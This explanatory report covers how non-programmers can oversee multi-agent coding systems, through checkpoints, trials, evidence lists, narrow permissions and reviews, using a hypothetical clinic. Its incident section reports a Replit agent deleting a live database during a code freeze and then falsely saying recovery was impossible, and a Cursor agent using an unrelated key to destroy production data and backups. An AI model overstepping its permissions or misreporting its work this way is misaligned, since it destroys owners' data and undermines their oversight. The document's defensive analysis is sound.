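Work that depends on the answer has to wait for it. Gulati and colleagues explain why with a simple model. An answer that would have been worth V at the start is worth at most V(1 − C(t)) at time t, where C(t) is the share of the steps taken by then that depend on the missing information. If 40% of the steps so far depend on how packages work, at most 60% of the answer's original value is left. The model assumes that agents can't undo those steps. Agents can usually rewrite code, so in practice much of the loss is extra work and the risk that they overlook something during the repair.

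Waiting for the owner's answer matters more when there are several workers. If the orchestrator guesses while the owner is treating a patient, the database, invoice and test workers could all build on that guess, and the orchestrator would have to repair all three parts if it was wrong. Its plan already shows which tasks depend on which, so it can pause the tasks that depend on the answer and let the login worker continue.

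A pause can also be partial. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists narrowing an agent's permissions as one way to intervene, along with pausing the agent and escalating to a person. The invoice worker could lose permission to change the billing rules but keep working on the layout of the printed invoice.

For long jobs, Roitman suggests that the agent email the person, save its state and resume once it has an answer. If the owner doesn't reply until the evening, the billing rules will be a day late, but the login can be finished by then.

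## What a checkpoint should show someone who cannot read code

When the orchestrator stops to ask a question, the clinic owner may read it between patients and answer in a few seconds, so the wording matters. She approved "support ten-session packages" because the phrase fitted what she meant. A better question could have exposed the orchestrator's misreading before any worker started.

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, offers a starting point. Jarmak runs a group of coding agents that should interrupt a person only over suspected mistakes and decisions about scope or trust. Each interruption must:

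- name the outcome at stake
- ask a question that the person can answer in one line
- list the options
- give a recommendation
- explain why the system can't decide

Jarmak wrote this list for engineers and has not measured whether it saves their attention or catches more mistakes. The list needs some changes for a reader who cannot program.

### The five items for a non-programmer

Here is how a message about the ten-session packages might look to each kind of reader. The wording and numbers are invented.

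| Item | For an engineer | For the clinic owner |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome at stake | Incorrect billing for package accounts | 23 patients who have already paid could get another bill |
| Question | Treat packages as a per-visit discount? | Maria has paid for ten sessions and used three. What does she pay after her next visit? |
| Options | Discount, prepaid balance, no package logic | Nothing, €45, €60, something else, I don't know |
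| Recommendation | Prepaid balance | None, because this is the clinic's own rule |
| Why the system can't decide | The imported data conflicts with the brief | Your patient list counts the sessions left, but your price list doesn't mention packages |

If the agents have misunderstood the request, a good question will get an answer they did not expect. "Should the system support ten-session packages?" is easy to answer but useless, because the owner would say yes whether or not the orchestrator had understood her. If the orchestrator expects Maria to pay €45 and the owner answers "nothing", her answer shows that it has misread the request.

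A checkpoint should offer only a few options, each describing a result. It should also offer "something else" because the agents may not have thought of the right answer.

Recommendations are more useful for choices where the agents know more than the owner. When the choice is about her own prices, the agents have little to base a recommendation on except the interpretation they are trying to check, and suggesting an answer could lead her to accept it. Jarmak describes a 2021 experiment in which Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested "cognitive forcing functions" on 199 participants. These functions make people think before they accept an AI's answer, and they reduced acceptance of wrong answers, while explanations did not.

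A checkpoint could apply this by asking for the owner's answer before showing what the agents assumed. But participants liked the most effective measures least, and the measures mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. It therefore makes sense to save this step for important matters, such as money and patient records.

The reason for asking also shows whether the owner can decide or the agents need a programmer. Jarmak warns that if a person can't see the relevant evidence or stop the action, putting their name on the decision makes it look legitimate without reducing the risk.

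### Turning a technical choice into a consequence

Suppose the database worker asks whether to enable row-level security, a setting that makes the database itself control which records each user can read. The owner can't judge the setting, but she knows who should see what. The orchestrator could instead ask her, "Should one patient be able to see another's invoices?"

To translate a question like this, the orchestrator has to work out how each option would affect patients, staff and the clinic's money. If the owner would care about the difference, the orchestrator can describe it and ask her to choose. Otherwise, it should decide for itself or consult a programmer.

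| Technical choice | Question for the owner |
|---|---|
| Enable row-level security? | Should one patient be able to see another's invoices? What about a parent and a child? |
| Erase deleted records or only hide them? | If reception deletes a patient by mistake, for how long should you be able to get the record back? |
| How long should a login last? | After how many minutes should the computer at reception log itself out? |
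| Which method should protect stored passwords? | None, because she has no basis for choosing |

The answer to the basic invoice question is obviously no, so the orchestrator could state the rule as an assumption and ask only about the exception, which the owner may not have considered.

Her answer settles what the software should do, but it isn't evidence that the software does it. If a later report listed invoice access as "approved by the owner", readers could easily think she had approved the way the software protects invoices, when she had approved only the rule it should follow.

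The translation may also leave out something important, such as an extra cost or a delay, so the message should link to the original technical question and its evidence. The owner can then forward them to a programmer. Jarmak similarly argues that shortened review material helps only if the reviewer can still reach what it leaves out.

### Asking with examples

The question about Maria describes a case and asks the user for the result. TiCoder, an early system described in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024), finds such cases automatically. A model writes several versions of a program and several tests, and the system runs every test on every version. It then asks the user about the test that divides the versions most evenly into those that pass and those that fail.

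TiCoder scores each test by counting the versions that pass and the versions that fail, then dividing the smaller count by the larger. After the user answers, TiCoder discards the versions that contradict the answer. If the split is even, this removes about half of them, whichever answer the user gives.

Suppose a model writes six versions of the clinic's billing rule. For Maria's next visit, three versions produce no bill and three produce a €45 bill, so this case scores 3/3 = 1. For a patient without a package, all six produce a €60 bill, so the score is 0/6 = 0. The system would ask about Maria's visit even if no agent had noticed that the request was unclear.

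It would not ask about her if all six versions contained the same misreading. That would be likely if the model wrote them from the orchestrator's brief, so the model should write them from the owner's own message. Even then, all the versions could share a mistake.

Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder with 15 programmers, six from industry and nine from academia. (*Intent Formalization* (2026) later described them all as professional developers.) In each of three tasks, participants looked for the one correct program among five suggestions. They had a different kind of help each time:

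| Help | Correct judgements | Reported mental load (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 45 |
| The system proposed two example results, and participants accepted or rejected them | 84% | 28 |
| Participants supplied the two results themselves | 64% | 30 |

For correct judgements, only the improvement from 40% to 84% was statistically significant. Part of that improvement was mechanical, because right answers removed one or two of the faulty programs before participants chose.

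In one task, the program had to find the smallest missing number in a list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw that answer accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer themselves said 3. Recognising a right result may be easier than working it out, though Fakhoury and colleagues caution that people might also have accepted 3 if the system had proposed it. In another task, the proposed results were wrong, and everyone who saw them rejected them.

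This suggests showing the clinic's owner several possible results without marking one as the expected answer. She also has an advantage over the programmers because she already knows the rule and doesn't have to work it out from a description.

Fakhoury and colleagues also simulated a user who always answered correctly. Within five questions, the accuracy of the system's top suggestion on short programming tasks rose by an average of about 46 percentage points. Real users make mistakes, so they would probably gain less.

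The user's answers remain useful after the first version is finished. *Intent Formalization* notes that approved examples can stay in the project as regression tests, which check that later changes haven't broken anything. If the owner confirms that Maria pays nothing, the system can check this after every change, so a later worker is less likely to drop the rule unnoticed. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a survey, suggests asking people when the expected behaviour is unclear and keeping their answers with the tests. It proposes comparing this approach with having people approve every test.

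### Plain steps and shared plans

Another early approach was to translate code back into ordinary language. *What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023, a different team from the one that studied unstated requirements) tested this with 24 spreadsheet users. A model turned each request into code, and the system ran it and showed the result. Participants never saw the code, but for half of them the system restated it as short steps that they could edit and run again, a method the paper calls "grounded abstraction matching".

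One task was to count how many times New Orleans had won the Super Bowl. A participant saw from the steps that the code had searched the column of host cities, and had it search the column of winners instead. Participants who saw the steps were also better at recognising a partly correct answer and building on it.

However, everyone in both groups completed all three tasks, and the groups did not differ significantly in time, number of attempts or workload. Some participants had little or no programming experience, but many already wrote formulas or code.

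The system derived these steps from the code. A work report is less dependable because it is the agent's own account of what it did, which may be wrong. For the clinic, a restated billing rule might include the step "charge package patients €45 after each visit", and the owner would see at once that it was wrong.

A whole booking system would be harder to restate this way. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) points out that the spreadsheet users could judge the results directly, but someone has to read or run a project with many files to see what it does. So plain steps are probably most useful for a few rules the owner knows well, such as those on prices and cancellations.

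Users can also help write the plan. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system whose orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, write code and handle files. Users can edit the plan before work starts and take over the browser at any time. The system asks for approval before any action its developers labelled always irreversible. For possibly irreversible actions, a model decides whether to ask.

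Twelve people familiar with AI agents tried Magentic-UI for an hour and gave it an average of 74.6 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. Seven often changed the plan before work began, usually to add their own preferences. Some wanted more clarifying questions, and two preferred to get several at once. Four wanted an option other than approving or rejecting an action.

A separate experiment used a simulated user who had background information about each task. With this user, the system solved 51.9% of 162 tasks, compared with 30.3% when it worked alone, although it asked for help in only 10% of tasks. Some of the improvement may have come from the simulated user's answers, since it supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks. The clinic owner also has background information that the agents lack, but she may not always understand their questions.

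### Whether clear explanations improve judgement

A clear message can make a wrong result more convincing. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied how well people find an agent's errors, starting with the same Magentic-UI sessions. Participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Shared planning did not prevent this kind of error, because the agent guessed while carrying out the plan.

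In a second study, 12 people judged finished answers using three kinds of summary. They recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong when given a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% when given a text linked to screenshots, and 65% when given a list of requirements and assumptions. Each kind of summary was used on different tasks, so the comparison is rough. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

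Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then improved the list and tested it with 12 new people. Each person judged four answers with the ordinary record of the agent's work and four with the improved view. The counts in this table follow from the averages in their results:

| | Ordinary record | Requirements and assumptions added |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were right | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
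| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People found errors faster with the improved view, but they didn't find more errors, and they were more confident when they accepted a wrong answer. With so few participants, the size of the confidence effect is very uncertain. The view's design may have contributed to the effect, because it put a green tick next to every requirement the agent had recorded as met, even if the record was wrong.

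All participants in these three studies worked for a large technology company and had some experience with agents. The non-programmers in Virk and Liu's study were much more like the clinic owner, and they too missed important flaws. Virk and Liu also cite earlier research in which explanations, even incorrect ones, made people rely more on AI recommendations.

An explanation can still help if it makes checking easier. Jarmak cites five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people engaged more with the task when checking took less effort or the consequences of an error were clearer. Explanations that had either effect reduced reliance on wrong answers. Jarmak therefore suggests asking what an explanation lets a reader check that was previously impossible or too much work. By that standard, a trial invoice for Maria is more useful than a description of the calculation.

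Participants in the aquarium task had to look up the right answer, while the clinic owner already knows what Maria should pay. This gives good reason to expect the owner to do better with examples, although none of these studies tested non-programmers overseeing an orchestrator. She doesn't know the right answer for a security setting, so an explanation might only make her more confident. A checkpoint should not ask her to confirm that such a setting is safe.

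### Trials, evidence and a list of what nobody checked

Before release, the orchestrator could ask the owner to mark a made-up patient's visit as complete and type in the invoice total. Typing in the total makes her look at it, whereas she could easily answer yes to "Did it work?" without checking. Jarmak draws a similar contrast between "Have you reviewed this?" and a question about which access rule changed and which refused attempt shows that the rule still holds.

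The trial should cover the point where the rule changes. A patient with a ten-session package should get no bill after the tenth visit and a €60 bill after the eleventh. The orchestrator can create one fictional patient who has used nine sessions and another who has used ten, so the owner doesn't have to enter every visit.

Each claim in the message should come with its own evidence. The release message might contain this list:

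| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Prepaid patients get no extra bill | You tried the tenth and eleventh visits | You checked this |
| Patients can't open each other's invoices | The server refused all 14 attempts by a test patient | Tested in part, needs a programmer |
| Refunds reach the patient's card | The agents used a stand-in for the payment service | Not checked with the real service |
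| Two patients can't book the same slot | None | Not checked |

"Not checked" should look different from "passed" and "failed". One participant in research by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues preferred the list of requirements partly because it showed what the agent could not find. The other summaries made the result look more certain than it was. Two participants in the final study suspected that details were missing when the agent listed few or no assumptions.

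A short list of unchecked items could mean that the agents were thorough or that they forgot something. The system could make omissions easier to see by requiring a status for each of a fixed set of topics, such as payments, access, double booking and backups. The status should depend on the agents' records and test results, because a tick based only on an agent's claim would repeat any mistake in that claim.

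A confidence score cannot replace this evidence. Jarmak warns that an uncalibrated percentage looks precise and persuasive without being dependable. The owner could not tell what "95% confident" meant.

The evidence and the owner's approval should also apply only to the version she tried. If a worker later changes the invoice code, the orchestrator should rerun the automated tests and ask her to redo any trial the change affects.

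### What happens after "I don't know"

A guess by the owner may do more harm than no answer. In TiCoder, a wrong answer about an example removes every correct version of the program, so Fakhoury and colleagues call an option to skip the question "imperative".

A checkpoint should also distinguish a user who answers "I don't know" from one who doesn't answer. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a common format for recording work shared by people and agents. It has separate ways to approve, reject, change, escalate or decline to decide, and it distinguishes declining from running out of time. It also includes "whisper" prompts, narrow questions that an agent can ask during a task, each with a deadline, a set of possible answers and a default if nobody responds.

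CHAP is still a draft, and Shahid and colleagues report no user study of these prompts. They also acknowledge that the protocol can't prevent someone from approving work without reading it.

A timed default, which takes effect if the owner doesn't answer by a deadline, suits a small, reversible choice such as the order of items in a menu. It would be dangerous for a message to every patient, because the owner may just be busy. Jarmak lists forced defaults among the signs that acquiescence has replaced judgement in a review step. If an action is irreversible, the work should stay paused until the owner answers.

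When the owner answers "I don't know", the orchestrator has three reasonable responses:

- It can choose a safe default, which should be easy to undo and should not harm anyone in the meantime. The software could save Maria's invoice as a draft without sending it.
- It can direct the question to someone qualified. The clinic's bookkeeper may know how packages work, while a programmer would need the technical version of a question about access.
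- It can wait and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer.

Before the owner chooses "I don't know", the message should state which of these will happen. Otherwise, she may guess because she thinks choosing it will stop all the work. The question should also stay on a visible list until someone answers it, so a temporary default doesn't become permanent by accident.

### Six checkpoints for the clinic

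The table below applies these ideas to the clinic's software. The details are invented, and nobody has tested the checkpoints together. The orchestrator could combine the first two in one message, since both come before any worker starts.

| Trigger | Question | Evidence shown | If the owner is unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The briefs are ready, and the billing rule is unclear | Maria has paid for ten sessions and used three. What does she pay after her next visit? | The owner's original sentence, the "sessions left" column and a sample invoice for each option | Billing work waits while the owner asks her bookkeeper. Work on the login continues |
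| The briefs are ready, and the access rules have a gap | May a parent see a child's invoices? | A list of who could see what under each answer | Parents get no online access for now, and reception handles requests |
| Two workers find conflicting rules | Do you charge patients who cancel on the same day? | Three past invoices with a fee and a price list without one | The software charges no fee but records late cancellations |
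| A feature would add a running cost | Do you want to pay €20 a month for automatic refunds or make them by hand? | The provider's price and the number of refunds last year | Reception makes refunds by hand, and nobody signs a contract |
| The software is about to email every patient | Should this message go to these 412 people now? | The exact message, the list of recipients and a test copy in the owner's inbox | The software sends nothing |
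| The system is ready for release | What total do you see on each trial invoice, and do you accept the unchecked items listed here? | The trials, the evidence for each claim and a programmer's findings on access to patient records | The clinic keeps its old booking method, and the new system stays closed to patients until someone qualified has checked the open items |

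## How to limit the damage from errors that no check catches

Some errors will reach the clinic's live system however well the orchestrator asks its questions. The harm they do depends mostly on what the agents and the finished software can do, such as delete patient records or show them to strangers. In three incidents from 2025 and 2026, agents or strangers could do much more than the owners knew.

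### Two deletions and a leak

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, spent nine days building an app for its members with Replit's agent and no developer. According to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software, and the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent ran some database queries, got empty results, and deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies.

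Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that the agent admitted running commands without authorisation. The agent also falsely told Lemkin that recovery was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database, but SaaStr got its data back. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports that Lemkin accused the agent of a cover-up that included made-up reports and user data. The agent may have made the false claim about recovery simply because it had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. Whatever the cause, a user who believed the claim could have given up on data that still existed.

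The agent could delete live data because Replit then used the same database for building an app and for running it. SaaStr hadn't realised this. Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive announced separate databases, an easier way to restore data, agent access to the documentation, and a planning mode that changes nothing. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a code freeze.

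In the second incident, nothing visibly went wrong. Palmer (2025) reports in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* that in March 2025 he and a colleague at Replit, a competitor of Lovable, examined a website built with Lovable. They altered one of the requests that the page sent to its database and got the email addresses of about 500 users. They then wrote a script to try the same thing on the homepages of 1,645 projects in Lovable's public showcase, and found inadequate protection in 170 of them, or about 10%. The exposed data included phone numbers, payment details and API keys, which are passwords that let one program use another, often at the owner's expense. The script didn't try any pages behind a login, so it could have missed other leaks.

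These sites lacked proper row-level security, the setting that limits who can read which records. Palmer doesn't record what the owners had asked for or what Lovable had told them, but he suspected that many did not understand the setting. Lovable added a security scanner in April 2025. By Palmer's account, it checked only whether a rule existed, not whether it was right, so an owner could pass the scan with an open database. Lovable disputes the National Vulnerability Database's entry, *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, which records its position that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. Under that position, the clinic owner would be responsible for a setting she can't judge.

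Similar leaks were still common a year later. In May 2026, the security company RedAccess reported 380,000 publicly accessible items made with tools from Lovable, Replit and two other companies. About 5,000 contained sensitive corporate data, according to OODA Loop's *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data*. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that one was a hospital app with summaries of conversations between doctors and patients.

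The third incident took nine seconds and happened at PocketOS, which makes software that car rental businesses use for bookings and payments. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Crane, describes how a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in a test environment in April 2026 when a login failed. The agent searched for another key and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that key to manage web addresses, but it gave full access to the company's account with Railway, its hosting provider. The agent used it to delete the storage that held the live database and its backups.

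Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and its instructions prohibited destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. The agent's own account after the event is weak evidence of the cause. Crane first had to restore a three-month-old copy. Railway later recovered the data, as both sides confirmed to 6abc (*'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

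Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway already let people undo a storage deletion for 48 hours if they made it through the website, but not if a program sent the command. It has since extended the 48 hours to deletions by programs and delayed the deletion of backups. Crane writes that every Railway key had full access, while Abdelwahab writes that narrower keys existed but that the set-up process didn't make the right choice obvious. If a software company could choose the wrong key, we can't reasonably expect the clinic owner to avoid the same mistake.

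SaaStr and Crane each describe a single agent, and Palmer doesn't say how many agents built the exposed sites, so these incidents don't show that orchestration causes such damage. Still, a project with an orchestrator and five workers probably needs tighter limits, because any of the six agents could find a stray key and the owner sees less of what each one does.

### Protections that need no judgement from the user

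Both deletions happened despite written instructions. Crane concludes that such instructions only advise a model, and that the systems which carry out its commands must enforce the limits. An order never to touch live data is therefore much weaker than a key that can't open the live database. The clinic could use six protections of the second kind:

| Protection | What it would contain | What it would not contain |
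|---|---|---|
| Separate test and live systems | An agent deletes patient records while building a feature | The owner releases faulty code to the live system |
| Narrow permissions for each worker | The invoice worker rewrites the login | The invoice worker gets the invoices wrong |
| Backups that agents can't delete | The appointment diary disappears | Strangers have already copied the diary |
| Staged release | All 412 patients get a wrong bill | The first 20 patients get one |
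| Spending limits | Agents repeat a failed repair all night | A small payment goes to the wrong person |
| Secure defaults | An agent forgets to write an access rule | An agent writes a rule that lets too many people in |

Replit now gives each app a test database and a live one. According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent can change the test database but can only read the live one. That prevents a repeat of the SaaStr deletion, though an agent that can read patient records could still reveal them. Some older apps may still use one database for both, and the owner has to compare two connection addresses to find out.

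Changes to the structure of the test database also reach the live one when the owner publishes a new version. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval, so the owner again has to use her judgement. Suppose a worker renames the "sessions left" column to "prepaid sessions". Replit asks the owner to confirm that this is a rename. If she doesn't, the system drops the data in the old column, and she loses the count of sessions her patients have paid for but not yet used. She can avoid this without understanding databases by creating a publish preview, a temporary copy of the live system with the changes applied, and looking up Maria's remaining sessions there.

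**Narrow permissions.** Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote the most detailed official advice on permissions, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026; CISA, 2026). It recommends that each agent have its own identity, the fewest permissions its task requires, and keys that expire when the job is done. The clinic's invoice worker would get access to the invoice code and a test copy of the price list, but no key to the live database, the email service or the bank account.

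The orchestrator needs limits too. The agencies warn of a "confused deputy", an agent with broad permissions that someone with fewer permissions uses to do what they can't do themselves. If the invoice worker can't delete a table but the orchestrator will delete it at the worker's request, the worker's limit doesn't protect the table. The agencies also recommend that agents be unable to change their own permissions or edit the logs of their actions. A detector that compares an agent's work report with its logs is useful only if the agent can't alter those logs.

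A backup protects against an agent only if the agent's keys don't give it access to the backup. PocketOS had backups, but as far as its founder could tell, one command deleted them along with the original data. For more than 30 hours, he didn't know whether anyone could recover the data.

A delay before permanent deletion also helps if it is long enough for someone to notice the error. The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday afternoon. A 48-hour delay would have ended on Sunday, and a clinic that closed for the weekend would not find out until Monday. Replit allows seven days to recover a deleted live database. The clinic should also keep a separate daily copy, and someone should try restoring it before the first patient books.

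Restoring an old copy can cause new errors. After Crane went back to the three-month-old backup, his newest customers no longer existed in the PocketOS database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. At the clinic, a restored database might show yesterday's invoices as unpaid, and the software might bill those patients again. The software should therefore send no bills after a restoration until someone has compared its records with the payment service's.

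**Staged release.** The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to give agents more access and autonomy in steps, and to reverse a step after failures. The clinic can release its software in the same way, starting with 20 of its 412 patients. If 23 of the 412 have prepaid and the owner picks the 20 at random, there is about a 31% chance that she picks no prepaid patients, in which case the billing mistake would go unnoticed until the full release. She should deliberately include a few prepaid patients, and perhaps a child and someone who often cancels.

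A small release limits how much data a stranger can copy, provided the new system starts with only those 20 patients' data rather than the whole patient list. It won't reveal a leak, because nobody sees anything unusual when a stranger copies a record.

**Spending limits.** The clinic needs one limit on what the agents cost and another on what the finished software can pay out. The joint guidance describes agents that keep replanning and handing each other unclear subtasks until they exhaust the system's resources. A budget for each job stops that, and Replit already asks users to set one for Missions. A daily limit on refunds would limit the loss from a fault in the refund code. The bank or payment service should enforce it, since an agent that makes a mistake in the refund code could also make one in a limit written there. Spending limits on API keys also reduce the damage from a leak.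 Palmer found exposed keys that strangers could have used at the owner's expense.

**Secure defaults** can turn a fault the owner can't see into one she can. If every new database table is closed until someone opens it, a forgotten rule produces an empty page instead of a working page that exposes the data. The owner would notice an empty invoice page within a minute. An agent might still repair the page by opening the table to everyone, so the platform also has to test what each rule permits, which Lovable's first scanner didn't do.

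Backups and spending limits can't undo a leaked record or an email to the wrong patient. A refund may correct a mistaken charge, but a payment to the wrong person may be hard to recover. The agents should therefore have to stop before taking such actions, and they should build and test with made-up patients. The clinic can also leave out data that the software doesn't need. A booking page needs a name, a phone number and a time, but not the therapist's notes.

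### When a qualified person should review the software

Official advice is more cautious than that of the companies that sell these products. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. Their advice is mainly for governments, critical infrastructure and industry, and covers agents that operate inside an organisation's systems. An agent that works with invented data and never touches the live system poses less of that risk, but the software it builds may still be insecure.

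In March 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, one of the six agencies, described AI-generated code as an "intolerable" risk for many organisations, according to ITPro's *NCSC warns vibe coding poses a major risk to businesses*. Its head, Richard Horne, also sees a large opportunity to improve on hand-written software, provided the tools are designed not to introduce vulnerabilities, as Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference* reports. The agency's "commandments" for secure vibe coding include models that are secure by default and the principle "trust but verify", according to SC Media UK's *AI coding tools must not propagate vulnerabilities, says NCSC head*. At the clinic, someone other than the owner would have to verify the code.

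A review is worth paying for if the software does any of the following:

- stores personal data
- takes or sends money
- affects someone's health or holds health records
- lets people outside the organisation open it

A tool that turns the price list into a poster on the owner's own computer does none of these four things. The booking system does at least three, and it does all four once it records why a patient is coming. SaaStr made a similar distinction after its own incident. It recommends AI coding tools for prototypes and applications that aren't critical, and says experienced developers should check changes that affect security.

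The reviewer can find some of the worst faults without reading every line. Palmer found the exposed Lovable projects without reading their owners' code. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, describes another quick discovery, on a social network for AI agents. The network's founder said he hadn't written a single line of its code. Wiz's researchers browsed the site as ordinary visitors and within minutes found a key that let anyone read and change the whole live database.

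In a first review of the clinic's system, the reviewer could try to open one patient's invoices as another patient and as a visitor with no login, search the pages for exposed keys, list which agents still have access to live data, restore a backup, and make a small refund through the real payment service. This review would probably catch faults like Lovable's and Moltbook's. It could still miss the login page that reveals usernames through its response time, so the reviewer should also look more closely at the login and access code in a system with this much patient data. The owner would still have to check the billing rules, since a programmer wouldn't know what Maria should pay.

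One review doesn't cover later versions. In May 2025, two months after reporting the leak, Palmer returned to the first Lovable site, which a Lovable employee maintained. Its access rules seemed to work for people who had logged in, but he could bypass them completely by removing the login details from the request. He could also add a record marked "paid" without paying. The clinic should therefore arrange another review whenever the agents change access or payments, and the reviewer should repeat the earlier attempts.

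Larger organisations also have to find the tools their employees have built. RedAccess's chief executive, Dor Zvi, told Axios that people create software and use it on behalf of their company without permission, and that he doesn't think it is feasible to teach everyone about security. If he is right, a policy that asks employees to report their own tools will miss many of them.

It would probably work better to control access to what a useful tool eventually needs, such as company data, staff logins or a public web address. The joint guidance recommends a register of approved agents and keys, with access denied to any not on it. An organisation could extend that rule to software its employees build with agents. To get real data, an employee would register the tool and answer the four questions in the list above. Approval could be automatic if every answer was no. Otherwise, a security reviewer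 would need to check the tool, which would run on invented data inside the company until the review was complete. The register should also name the person responsible for each tool, since the guidance advises organisations to decide in advance who owns the risk.

Reviewers can use lists of known threats from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, and MITRE, a research organisation. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend both, but caution that OWASP's 2025 list and MITRE's catalogue focus on weaknesses in language models and may miss attacks specific to agents. OWASP addresses those attacks in a separate top ten for agent applications, which the directorate's guidance lists as further reading.

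### The legal requirement for competent overseers

The EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, but this duty does not apply yet. It was due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*) and 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products (Loyens & Loeff, *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*). Even then, most software that non-experts build will fall outside the rule, because the rule covers particular uses, such as analysing CVs, evaluating exams and assessing loan applications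 (Euronews, 2025). Taking bookings is not one of these uses, and a program that follows fixed billing rules may not count as an AI system, even if an AI wrote it. The rule could apply if the clinic's owner added an AI feature to rank job applicants. Data protection law applies to her patients' records in either case.
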